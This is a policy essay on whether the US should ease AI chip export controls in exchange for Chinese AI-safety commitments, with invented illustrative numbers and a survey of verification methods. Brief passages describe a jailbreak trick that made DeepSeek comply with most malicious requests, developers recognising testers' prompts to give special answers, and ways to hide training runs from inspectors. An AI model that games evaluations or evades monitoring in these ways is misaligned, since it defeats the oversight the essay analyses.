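(q − q0) × S > L

Here q is the chance that China behaves safely with the deal, and q0 is the chance without it. S is what safe behaviour is worth to the US, and L is what the US loses by having a smaller lead in AI.

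q0 is above zero because the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear terrorists with AI-designed viruses, and would take some precautions even if the US offered nothing in return. The US should make concessions only for additional precautions. All the numbers in the next table are invented, and the units of S and L are arbitrary.

| | Optimistic set | Sceptical set |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance of safe behaviour with a deal | 50% | 35% |
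| q0, chance without a deal | 30% | 30% |
| S, value of safe behaviour | 100 | 100 |
| (q − q0) × S | 20 | 5 |
| L, cost of a smaller lead | 10 | 30 |
| Result for the US | Gains 10 | Loses 25 |

Dividing both sides by S shows how much a deal must raise the chance that China behaves safely. The increase must be more than 10 percentage points in the optimistic set and more than 30 in the sceptical set, where it would more than double that chance.

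### A sweetener for a safety pact

Mallaby supported the controls in a long Washington Post essay in January 2023. He told The Wire China in spring 2026 that he had changed his mind, partly because of an eight-day book tour in China. In about 30 conversations there, people kept bringing up AI safety unprompted, although friends from the Biden administration had told him the Chinese didn't care about it. He admits this is a small sample, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating.

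Mallaby separates the danger that China will use AI against the US from the danger that criminals and terrorists will use it against everyone. During the Cold War, the US used deterrence against the Soviet Union, while the non-proliferation regime was meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. He wants a similar regime for AI, and thinks the US can't build one without China.

Open-weight models worry Mallaby most, because users can strip out the safeguards. In a podcast debate with McGuire, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, he recalled that when hackers in Mexico used Anthropic's model Claude in a cyberattack, the company could cut off their access. Nobody can do that with a model running on the attacker's own computers. Mallaby therefore wants both governments to review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines,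 and to stop companies from releasing them as open weights.

He says that loosening the controls would be "a trade worth considering" if it helped to get that agreement. He would not give them up unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin with the controls in place. In the inequality, he believes L is small, because China is only months behind, and S is very large. A modest change in China's behaviour would then be enough to justify the trade, but he is not at all certain that the US could get it.

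McGuire's main reply is that L is growing. He says the Biden administration expected the controls to hurt more each year, as the best models needed more chips. He told Mallaby that Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and that Huawei's own plans imply its best chip will be 17 times worse in two years. If he is right, a Chinese model's six-month lag in 2026 is weak evidence of how far behind Chinese models will be in 2028.

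Mallaby answers that a lead in models matters less than it seems. A law firm, for example, needs its clients' consent, secure systems and new working habits before it can use a better model, so a country that adopts AI faster could make up for being a few months behind. McGuire accepts this for a short lead but not for one of 18 to 24 months. They therefore disagree more about whether the controls can still produce a much larger lead than about how far ahead the US is now.

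The interviewer from The Wire China raised a harder problem. If Chinese companies are going to restrict their models anyway, the US would be giving up its controls for something it would soon get without a deal. A Chinese chief executive had told Mallaby that he wasn't sure how long his company could keep its models open. Mallaby replied that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home but let companies release it abroad, where it would mostly disrupt other countries. That is a good answer, but it also implies that the US should trade the controls only for commitments that cover releases abroad.

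He has less to say about an objection from Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard expert on treaties, who thinks it is harder to define what an AI treaty would forbid than what a nuclear treaty would. A nuclear warhead looks nothing like a civilian reactor, but the same AI model can find a software flaw for an engineer who will fix it or a hacker who will exploit it.

### If the controls no longer work

MacCarthy's view seems to support Mallaby's, because he thinks the controls mainly help Beijing push its companies towards self-sufficiency. Brookings' *Ball game’s over* (2026) makes the case more fully by comparing chips with bank cards. China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. It agreed to open the market after losing a World Trade Organization case in 2012, but Mastercard didn't process its first domestic payment there until 2024.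 Chinese shoppers put up with worse service in the meantime. The government may likewise accept weaker AI models for several years so that it can build its own chip industry.

If L is close to zero, almost any Chinese concession would be worth having. But MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the US should not even consider trading more powerful chips for limits on China's open models. They want the dialogue to be an exchange of technical knowledge, in which each country adopts safety measures because it finds them useful. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each president already wanted humans to control the decision to use them, so the two sides only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

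MacCarthy and Schonander also expect that China would see pressure on its open models as an attempt to hold back its companies, which rely on free downloads to spread their technology around the world. Open models are what Mallaby most wants to restrict. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right about how much Beijing values open models, older chips are unlikely to be enough to persuade it to restrict them.

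One objection is that Chinese companies still pay high prices for Nvidia's servers, and their leaders complain about the controls. DeepSeek's founder has called the controls his company's biggest constraint, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). An executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

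Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but points out that they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a very good model cheaply. The Brookings article's reasoning also implies that the companies' wishes are irrelevant, because the government decides what they may import. That point is persuasive for the H200, which Beijing has mostly kept out, but much less so for rented compute, memory and chipmaking tools, which Beijing has not refused.

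Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued in February for easing the controls, on the grounds that AI progress had levelled off and delaying China by a few years would therefore gain the US little. About six weeks later, Anthropic announced Mythos. The article accepted that a strict blockade might make sense if much more powerful AI were close, so its reasoning now favours keeping the controls.

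### Narrow talks and no payment

The day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Singer wrote that the US should reject any "chips for safety" deal, and that a grand bargain to end the AI competition was neither realistic nor desirable. He doesn't spell out his reasons for rejecting the chips deal. Most of his article is about what the two countries could do without such a deal.

Singer would start with the testing of models for extreme risks. Officials could compare how they organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave. They would keep secret both the prompts they use to extract sensitive information and any specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that could help someone build a weapon. He also wants the US government to consult American AI companies so that it doesn't accidentally give away their secrets.

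In effect, Singer hopes to raise q0. If Chinese testers learn to spot a dangerous ability earlier, China is more likely to behave safely without a deal, and the US keeps nearly all of its lead. Success would also reduce what a later deal could add. Suppose, in the optimistic set, that narrow talks raised q0 from 30% to 40%, while a deal would still raise it to 50%. The gain from the deal would fall from 20 to 10, which only equals what the US would lose by making it.

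But a good test doesn't oblige anyone to act on the result. A company could learn that its model helps people make a virus and still release the model, and Singer's plan includes no promise to hold such models back. Chinese practice gives some grounds for concern. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

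The best reply is that governments act on dangers they understand. Thorbecke also reports that China's monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had found that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety results as of 2025. The two counts cover different companies, so they don't prove that practice has improved. The growth in research is clearer, and it happened without any American offer to trade chips for safety commitments.

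Thorbecke agrees with Singer that the US should not trade chips for safety promises. She wants to protect the talks from the rest of the economic contest, so that each side can at least see what the other fears and how it is responding.

### Pressure first

McGuire thinks none of this will change China's behaviour while Beijing believes it can catch up. He considers three ways to change its mind. The US could loosen the controls and hope that China keeps its promises. The US could wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis. Or it could close every loophole in the controls and extend its lead from about eight months to 18 or 24 months. He favours the third option, along with a dialogue that covers only safety.

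McGuire thinks that if Beijing saw American AI as a serious danger to its security, it would accept limits on its own models in return for even modest limits on American ones. He also thinks China would then be more likely to comply, because it would expect superior American AI to catch any cheating. So he does envision an eventual trade, but one in which the US would offer limits on its own AI rather than chip sales.

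He has little confidence in a deal now, because he thinks China treats safety talks mainly as a way to get technology. He also expects a smaller US lead to be very harmful, since Chinese cyberattacks and military operations that use AI may soon be the largest threat to American security. He therefore belongs in the sceptical column of the table, probably with a higher L.

China's past attitude to arms control counts against McGuire's plan. China denounced the 1963 treaty in which the US, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and it exploded its first bomb the following year. McGuire notes that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. A country that sees arms control this way has the most reason to refuse an agreement when it is weakest.

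McGuire would presumably answer that China in 1963 could still hope to build a bomb, whereas a China two years behind in AI, and falling further behind, could not hope to catch up. But he says an agreement made today would be impossible to verify, so his argument depends on a much larger American lead making verification possible. He doesn't explain how American AI would detect a secret Chinese training run.

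Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in a paper published on 14 May, the day of the Beijing summit. The company wants the US to tighten the controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and says this could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and argues they would be most productive if the US had a large lead. It also fears that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety tests.

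Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this policy, and the models it wants to protect from distillation include its own. In the paper's preferred scenario for 2028, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a few autocracies. Researchers at China's Fudan University, writing about a separate policy essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his proposals could not be entirely separated from the company's business interests.

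The argument may still be right, and some of the evidence comes from other sources. A US government testing centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This suggests the US would benefit a lot from safer Chinese models, but it doesn't show whether a larger American lead would make DeepSeek more careful.

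Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, argues that technical talks will become harder if Washington publicly attributes China's progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition. In a post quoted by Domino Theory, he wrote that Anthropic doesn't explain how closer safety cooperation would survive "sharper competitive denial". On his view, tightening the controls could lower q0, an effect that McGuire leaves out.

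McGuire replies that export controls don't preclude cooperation on safety, and the Shenzhen summit gave him some support by going ahead despite the new controls. But Triolo was writing about technical cooperation, and a friendly summit is weak evidence that Chinese engineers will discuss their safety tests with Americans.

### The fear of containment

Chinese commentators often suspect that the safety talks are themselves a tool of American policy. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that they could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, according to Thorbecke. Xi said in July that the world must keep AI under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", an implicit reference to the United States.

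The same suspicion extends to complaints about distillation. Scholars at Fudan University describe the White House's April 2026 memorandum on the subject as part of a new round of technology controls. They see it as an addition to the blockade, though American officials may think they are protecting companies from copying.

American writers give the Chinese some reason to worry that the talks could be used to hold back Chinese AI. McGuire wants both a safety dialogue and the largest possible lead over China, and sees the lead as the way to get an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose using the talks to hold China back, but evidently think others might try.

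Mallaby reaches the opposite conclusion to McGuire's. He calls the controls an "act of aggression" and argues that they can't help a dialogue. Easing them would be a sacrifice for Washington, so it would do more than any assurance to convince China that safety is not a pretext. If so, an offer to ease them might change China's behaviour more than the value of the chips alone would.

However, a chips-for-safety exchange could look like the trap Beijing fears. China would give up its open models, which have taken years to spread around the world, in return for a supply of chips that Washington could cut off as suddenly as it did the H20. A cautious Chinese negotiator would therefore ask for something the US could not take back, such as chipmaking tools, and the US would then have to give up more.

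It is also uncertain how much China would do if the US offered nothing in return. At the White House in September, Xi urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). An optimist could take this as evidence that q0 is already high. A sceptic would reply that Xi gives up nothing by calling for safeguards that the American president has already rejected.

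### Placing each position

| | Would a deal change China's behaviour? | What would a smaller lead cost the US? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallaby | Possibly, and it is worth finding out | Little | Consider a trade |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Probably not much | Little | Keep safety talks separate from the controls |
| Singer | Doesn't say | Doesn't say | Reject a trade and discuss testing |
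| McGuire | Hardly at all for now | A great deal | Tighten the controls and talk only about safety |
| Anthropic | Engagement works better from a large lead | A great deal | Tighten the controls and support dialogue |
| Triolo | Proposes no trade; fears open denial will harm the talks | Less than McGuire thinks | Avoid open denial |

The invented numbers help to explain why MacCarthy and Schonander can think the controls are nearly useless and still reject a trade. Their view combines the low L of the optimistic set with the small change in behaviour of the sceptical one, so the deal would gain 5 and lose 10. If L were only 2, the gain would exceed the loss, but they would still object because they think bargaining would spoil the talks.

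The inequality omits a link between its two sides. A shipment that matters little to the US will usually matter little to China too, so Beijing won't concede much for it. A shipment large enough to change Beijing's policy would also narrow the American lead. A good offer would have to benefit China much more than it harms the US, and none of these writers identifies one.

More chips would probably also make Chinese models more capable, so a broken promise would do more harm. Suppose that in the optimistic set the harm from unsafe behaviour rises from 100 to 120 because of the deal:

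Without a deal: 70% × 100 = 70

With a deal: 50% × 120 = 60

The deal now prevents 10 units of harm instead of 20, which is only just enough to offset L. Mallaby's argument holds only if the extra chips make Chinese AI safer faster than they make it stronger.

### Does a larger lead buy time for safety?

McGuire and Anthropic both assume that a larger American lead is good for safety. The simplest reason is that a developer a year ahead can spend some of that year on tests without being overtaken.

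Mythos is the best example so far. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. On 9 June the company released a version with safeguards against dangerous questions about hacking and biology. The two-month delay would have helped much less if criminals could already have downloaded an equally capable Chinese model.

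But the US was only months ahead of China at the time, and that was enough. The example shows that some lead is useful, but it doesn't show that a 24-month lead would be much better than an eight-month one.

An American lab that leads China also has to compete with other American labs. Suppose a lab is two years ahead of its best Chinese rival but only one month ahead of its best American one. If it delays a model by three months for more tests, it loses customers to the American rival long before any Chinese company catches up. Thorbecke thinks American labs feel the strongest pressure from one another, not from China.

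Researchers at Fudan University have discussed a proposal to pause AI development that takes account of the same problem. A lab that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals without making AI much safer, so the leading labs in both countries would have to stop together. An American lead therefore allows more time for safety only if American companies agree to use it that way or their government makes them. According to Domino Theory, McGuire has argued that a lead would let Washington write the AI rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. But at the September summit, Trump said he would leave AI regulation as it was.

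The theoretical evidence is thin. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would produce safer outcomes. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. In the model, when teams don't know one another's strength, adding more teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but less dangerous at high ones. This is a reason to distrust simple claims about racing, but the result is about the number of competitors rather than the gap between them, so it doesn't settle whether the US should be eight months ahead or 24.

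### Does a smaller gap make agreement easier?

A larger lead might also help by giving Washington more leverage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that he didn't think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the US is. As a US official, he has reason to credit American strength, so his remark is weak evidence of Beijing's reasons for talking.

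The history of nuclear agreements supports both sides. The US and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the US had many more warheads. They didn't limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. This suggests that a weaker country may accept a hotline or a shared safety rule but will resist limits on its main weapons until it is closer to parity. McGuire credits the 1963 agreements to the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis nine months earlier, so even his best example doesn't show what the American lead achieved by itself.

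He gave Mallaby another example that fits Singer's position better. American engineers developed coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from setting off a nuclear weapon, and the US quietly cooperated with Moscow on the technology. Each government wanted the other's weapons to be secure. McGuire hopes for similar cooperation with China on AI, though he doubts it will come without pressure.

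Mythos is a more recent test, and the evidence from it is also mixed. The American advance made China more interested in AI safety, as McGuire would predict, but Washington's own interest came partly from the fear that its lead would be short. A two-year American lead might make Beijing more willing to negotiate but Washington less willing. McGuire's plan would require the US to accept at least modest limits on its own AI when its lead was largest.

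## What could an exchange contain, and could it be enforced?

Neither government seems to have published a proposal to trade chips for safety commitments. Washington could offer anything from explaining its rules to relaxing its limits on chipmaking tools, and China could promise anything from incident alerts to a cap on the size of its AI models. Only the smaller promises could be enforced today. A cap on training would need monitoring equipment that nobody has yet built and tested at scale.

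### What the US could offer

The smallest concession American officials could make is to explain to their Chinese counterparts what each control is for, how BIS chose its limits and what might lead it to change them. Sullivan did some of this in Beijing in 2024. Washington could stop at any time by leaving the subject off the next agenda, and China would keep only what it had learned.

A US promise to add no new chip controls, for example for a year, would address Beijing's loudest complaint. The Busan deal of October 2025 was similar. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls it a "freeze-for-freeze". BIS could end such a pause overnight by publishing a rule, but Chinese companies could use the pause to stock up, as they did with memory in 2024, and they would keep what they had bought. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts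 as a new control. Beijing might see a BIS letter to a single company or a new act of Congress as a breach, and no president can rule out new legislation.

BIS could also license chips in instalments. This would limit the loss, because BIS could refuse the next batch at any time, but it couldn't recall chips that had already arrived. China also may not value the chips much. When Trump approved sales of the H200, Chinese authorities reportedly planned to exclude some of those chips from domestic subsidy programmes, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

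In theory, Nvidia could build chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a fresh licence code. Washington could then disable a delivered chip almost as easily as a rented one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea but says that making such chips tamper-proof remains a major technical challenge. China would also have good reason to refuse them. The US once considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear weapons, but Pakistan's government feared that Washington could use it to disable the weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody found a way to settle that doubt.

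Supervised remote access is easier to withdraw. The US could license foreign data centres to rent more compute to Chinese companies than the November 2026 rule allows, if the operators reported who used the chips and how heavily. An operator could cut off a customer within minutes, though the customer would keep any model it had already trained and downloaded. As Harack and colleagues point out, the country that owns the chips can earn money from them without losing physical or legal control. Chinese companies, however, couldn't count on the service lasting.

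Chipmaking tools are at the other extreme. The US and its allies could stop supplying parts and repairs, but a machine might keep working for years. One immersion lithography machine could, in theory, print the processors for about 870,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) a year. If it ran at a quarter of that rate for five years after a deal collapsed, it would still supply:

870,000 × 25% × 5 ≈ 1.1 million H100e

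That is more than Huawei's whole estimated output for 2026, provided China had enough memory to finish the chips.

| US offer | How quickly the US could withdraw it | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the controls | At the next meeting | Information |
| No new controls for a period | As soon as BIS publishes a rule | Anything it bought during the pause |
| Chips in instalments | Before the next batch | Every chip already delivered |
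| Supervised remote access | Within minutes | Models already trained |
| Chipmaking tools | New sales at once, repairs over months | Machines that may last a decade or more |

Rented remote access could give China more compute than a small batch of chips, but the US could withdraw that access much faster than it could recover delivered chips. A cautious American negotiator would therefore offer remote access before offering chips.

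### What China could promise

China has already agreed to an incident channel, but by mid-November nobody had publicly explained what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The US could easily test whether someone answers, but checking whether China was reporting every serious incident would be much harder, and American officials would have to compare its alerts with what intelligence agencies, security companies and victims had found.

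A government would usually cheat by staying silent, or by sending a report too late and too vague to be useful. Governments also conceal accidents out of embarrassment. Harack and colleagues note that the Soviet Union tried to hide the Chernobyl meltdown, and that countries have failed to report consistently during major health emergencies even though international rules require it.

A promise to test models before release would go further. A student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), suggests testing whether a model can improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Because most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, American testers could download a new model and repeat the tests. For a closed model, they would need the developer's cooperation.

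A dishonest developer could test a safer version than the one it releases, or train its model on the test questions. Baker and colleagues add that the developer might recognise the testers' prompts or internet addresses and give them special answers. Keeping some questions secret would help. Sheehan has a more basic objection, that safety work done as "a half-hearted concession" to another country won't succeed. A company could pass every agreed test while ignoring a danger that none of them covers.

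China could also promise not to let companies publish the weights of dangerous models. The US could spot an open breach without inspectors, since anyone can see a published model. But the two governments would first have to agree on which models were too dangerous, and they might argue about who was to blame for a release, since a company could publish through an obscure foreign partner or claim that hackers had stolen the weights. Baker and colleagues suggest judging a government partly by whether it reports a company's violation itself. Even a prompt report wouldn't undo the damage, because nobody can recall copied weights.

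The largest promise would be a cap on training runs, which limits the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. Suppose the cap were 10²⁶ operations, and each H200 ran at 40% of its rated speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second. With 20,000 chips, a developer would reach the cap in:

10²⁶ ÷ (989.5 trillion × 40% × 20,000) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

A forbidden run would take 29 days with 100,000 chips. The more chips the US supplied, the less time inspectors would have to notice it.

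A developer could also hide a large run by splitting it among several data centres, renting chips in a third country, or describing it as other work, such as weather forecasting. The China Focus essay proposes outside audits of runs above a threshold, and estimates that about two dozen organisations across both countries are at the frontier. That is few enough to audit if they cooperate. But a fixed cap would achieve less each year, because better algorithms get more from the same compute. Baker and colleagues doubt that any such limit could hold back a particular ability indefinitely, and see it as a way to gain time to build defences.

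### How inspectors could check a data centre

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors verifying a cap would have to answer four questions: whether the developer did the work it reported, whether that work followed the rules, whether anyone used a known data centre for unreported work, and whether there is a hidden data centre. A cheat would exploit whichever of these the inspectors were worst at checking, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if a country can easily hide another one.

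Each owner of a large data centre would first declare the centre's location, how many chips it held and what they were used for. Inspectors would then visit and count the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, is an obvious model, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares its methods with what AI would require. The IAEA uses cameras that show signs of tampering and checks building designs for hidden rooms, and both methods would work in a data centre.

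Between visits, inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 500 kilometres and can't be in China. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows. The check fails if someone copies the key, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

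To find that out, inspectors would need records of computation. During training, a developer can save its code, its data and copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors can later pick a few intervals at random, repeat the training on computers they trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result. If a developer had falsified 1% of the intervals and the inspectors repeated 200, their chance of hitting at least one false interval would be:

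1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

In practice their chance would be lower, because researchers have found ways to forge records that pass this kind of test, and the tests for spotting such forgeries are still incomplete.

Accurate records could also leave out a secret job. Inspectors would therefore compare the reported work with the total work the chips had done, which they could estimate from power meters. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips reports 600,000 chip-days of work over 90 days, but inspectors estimate 850,000 from the meters. The difference of 250,000 chip-days equals almost 2,800 chips running the whole time. Baker and colleagues aim to catch violations of about that size, involving thousands of chips over several months. A smaller violation could fall within the meters' margin of error.

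China would have to decide whether to declare its smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates are equivalent to about 660,000 H100s. Declaring them would expose the smuggling networks and the companies that bought from them. If China left them out, its first declaration would be false, and it would have more than enough undeclared compute to break a cap. To get the chips declared, the US would probably have to promise not to punish the owners of any chip declared by a certain date.

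Satellites and intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres, but they might miss one underground or a training run spread over many small sites. Inspectors could also interview staff or encourage them to report violations. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini, so a large project would be hard to keep secret. But a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a state secret would be in great danger, and AI is reducing the number of engineers such a project would need.

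### Protecting secrets during inspections

A developer that handed over its training records would give away its most valuable secrets. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips such as Nvidia's H100, could reduce this risk. It lets two parties run a program they have both examined on data that neither shows to the other. An American test could then run on a Chinese model, with only the result leaving the machine. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this method with Anthropic.

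This technology is not yet secure enough to rely on against a determined government. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions. Harack and colleagues propose running the tests in a neutral data centre that both countries inspect and guard. But inspectors can't examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so some doubt would remain.

| Method | What it can establish | Does it exist? |
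|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are at a known site | Yes |
| Video inspection | The same, less reliably | Mostly |
| Timing a chip's replies | Its rough location | New |
| Satellites and intelligence | Possible hidden sites | Yes, but they can miss some |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects | Yes in other fields; reliability unclear |
| Confidential computing | The result of a test on a secret model | Yes, but probably hackable |
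| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the records are honest | In research |
| Power meters and network monitors | Large unreported jobs | Not as a proven system |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Compliance even at hidden sites | No |

The table draws on Baker and colleagues and, for the first three rows, on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

Harack and colleagues think governments could already verify a deal to share chips, if the seller could tolerate the risk of misuse. They think rules on what data centres compute can't yet be verified, but expect this to be possible after five years of serious effort. Monitors outside the chips might take only months to design and install, whereas new security features inside them would take years. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, warning that precise monitoring might need a sensor for every chip, which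 could mean millions of devices, and that no one has yet seriously tried to defeat many of the methods.

### An exchange in four stages

A deal could start with the concessions and promises that are easiest to reverse or check. The next table gives an example, in which all the quantities and dates are invented.

| Stage | Who moves first | What the other side does | What they check | On a breach |
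|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Months 1–3 | The US explains its controls and promises no new ones for nine months | China names the office that handles incident alerts and joins monthly drills | Whether BIS issues a rule, and whether China answers | Either side drops its promise |
| 2. Months 4–9 | Chinese developers test new models before release and withhold the weights of any that fail | The US licenses data centres abroad to rent them 50,000 H200s | American testers repeat the tests; operators report who uses the chips | The US suspends the rentals |
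| 3. Months 10–18 | China declares the data centres that will receive chips and admits inspectors | The US licenses five batches of 20,000 H200s | Inspectors count each batch before the next leaves | The US withholds the next batch |
| 4. When the equipment works | Both countries install monitors at a few sites, and China then caps its training runs | The US and its allies allow repairs to some restricted tools | Training records and power use | The repairs stop |

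The US moves first in stage 1 because it gives up little by making its promise and can easily withdraw it. China moves first in stages 2 and 3 because the US can't take back a trained model or a delivered chip. In stage 4 both countries install monitors before either makes its largest concession.

Suppose that in month 7 a Chinese company publishes a model it says has passed the tests, but American testers find that it gives detailed help with a biological weapon. The US shouldn't cancel the whole agreement immediately, because the two sides may have tested different versions or interpreted an answer differently. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, first asking for clarification, then investigating more closely, then imposing partial penalties. If China can't explain the result, the US suspends the rentals, which punishes the breach but doesn't remove the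 model from the internet. A better agreement would give American testers 30 days with each model before its release, on a secure computer because the weights would still be secret.

By the end of stage 3, China would have 100,000 more H200s. That is about 11% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, measured in computing power, and the US would have no way of getting them back. The deal would also become harder to enforce as the last batch approached. China has an incentive to comply if:

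p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the US detects a breach, F is the value to China of everything it has yet to receive, and G is what China gains by cheating. Suppose p is 60% and G is worth two batches of chips. To deter cheating, F must then exceed 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3 batches. China would comply while four or five batches remained, but might cheat once only three were left. If better inspections raised p to 90%, China would comply until only two were left. To remove the problem, the US would have to provide something with no final delivery, such as rented compute that it renews every few months for as long as China complies.

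Washington could cheat too, by using stage 3 to learn where China's data centres are and then finding an excuse to withhold the chips. China could expel the inspectors and resume publishing dangerous weights, but the US would still know the locations. Chinese officials who remember how quickly Washington stopped and restarted H20 sales would probably want the first batch of chips before they declared more than one or two sites.

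### Shared rules instead of one-sided controls

Under some proposals, the US would replace its controls by accepting the same rules on compute as China, rather than ease the controls to obtain safety commitments. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post, written after the tariff truce of May 2025, calls for Trump and Xi to sign a treaty against developing unsafe AI. The treaty would restrict developers only when their models came close to posing a global threat. A network of safety institutes that includes China would judge the models. The two countries would govern computing power "on equal terms" to make developers cooperate.

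*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a more drastic example agreement, which would delay AI far more capable than humans until someone can develop it safely. Countries would phase in its rules and try to locate existing AI chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest a more modest arrangement, in which the US could forbid particular uses of chips instead of restricting sales to a whole country, if inspectors could verify how buyers used them. American companies could then sell more chips, and Chinese hospitals or weather forecasters would no longer face restrictions aimed at weapons designers.

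The US and China have about 90% of the world's most advanced AI computing power, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, so an agreement between them would cover most of the field. But it wouldn't end export controls altogether, because a developer could move its work to a country that hadn't joined. To prevent that, the members might have to restrict chip sales to outsiders, in which case China would be helping to enforce the kind of rule it now condemns.

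Critics object that shared rules require trust that the two governments don't have. McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. Chinese officials can point to promises that the US kept only until the next dispute. Sheehan thinks trust between the two governments is unrealistic for now.

Supporters reply that verification is meant for countries that don't trust each other. The US and the Soviet Union were still rivals in 1987 when they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, after new ways of checking missiles had given negotiators more options. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without making governments or companies reveal their secrets.

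That reply is convincing about inspections in general, but the tools for inspecting AI aren't ready. Two governments that distrust each other would have to spend years building them together and allow foreign equipment into some of their most valuable facilities. If they exempted military and intelligence data centres, either government could use those sites to break the rules, but including them would require the US to let Chinese inspectors, or a neutral body, check work that it hides even from most of its own officials.

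*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests starting with the export controls. Washington already wants to know where exported chips are, and the methods it uses to locate them could later help verify an agreement on AI. The US could begin this work without China's consent, and would learn which methods people can fool before it had to rely on them in a deal.
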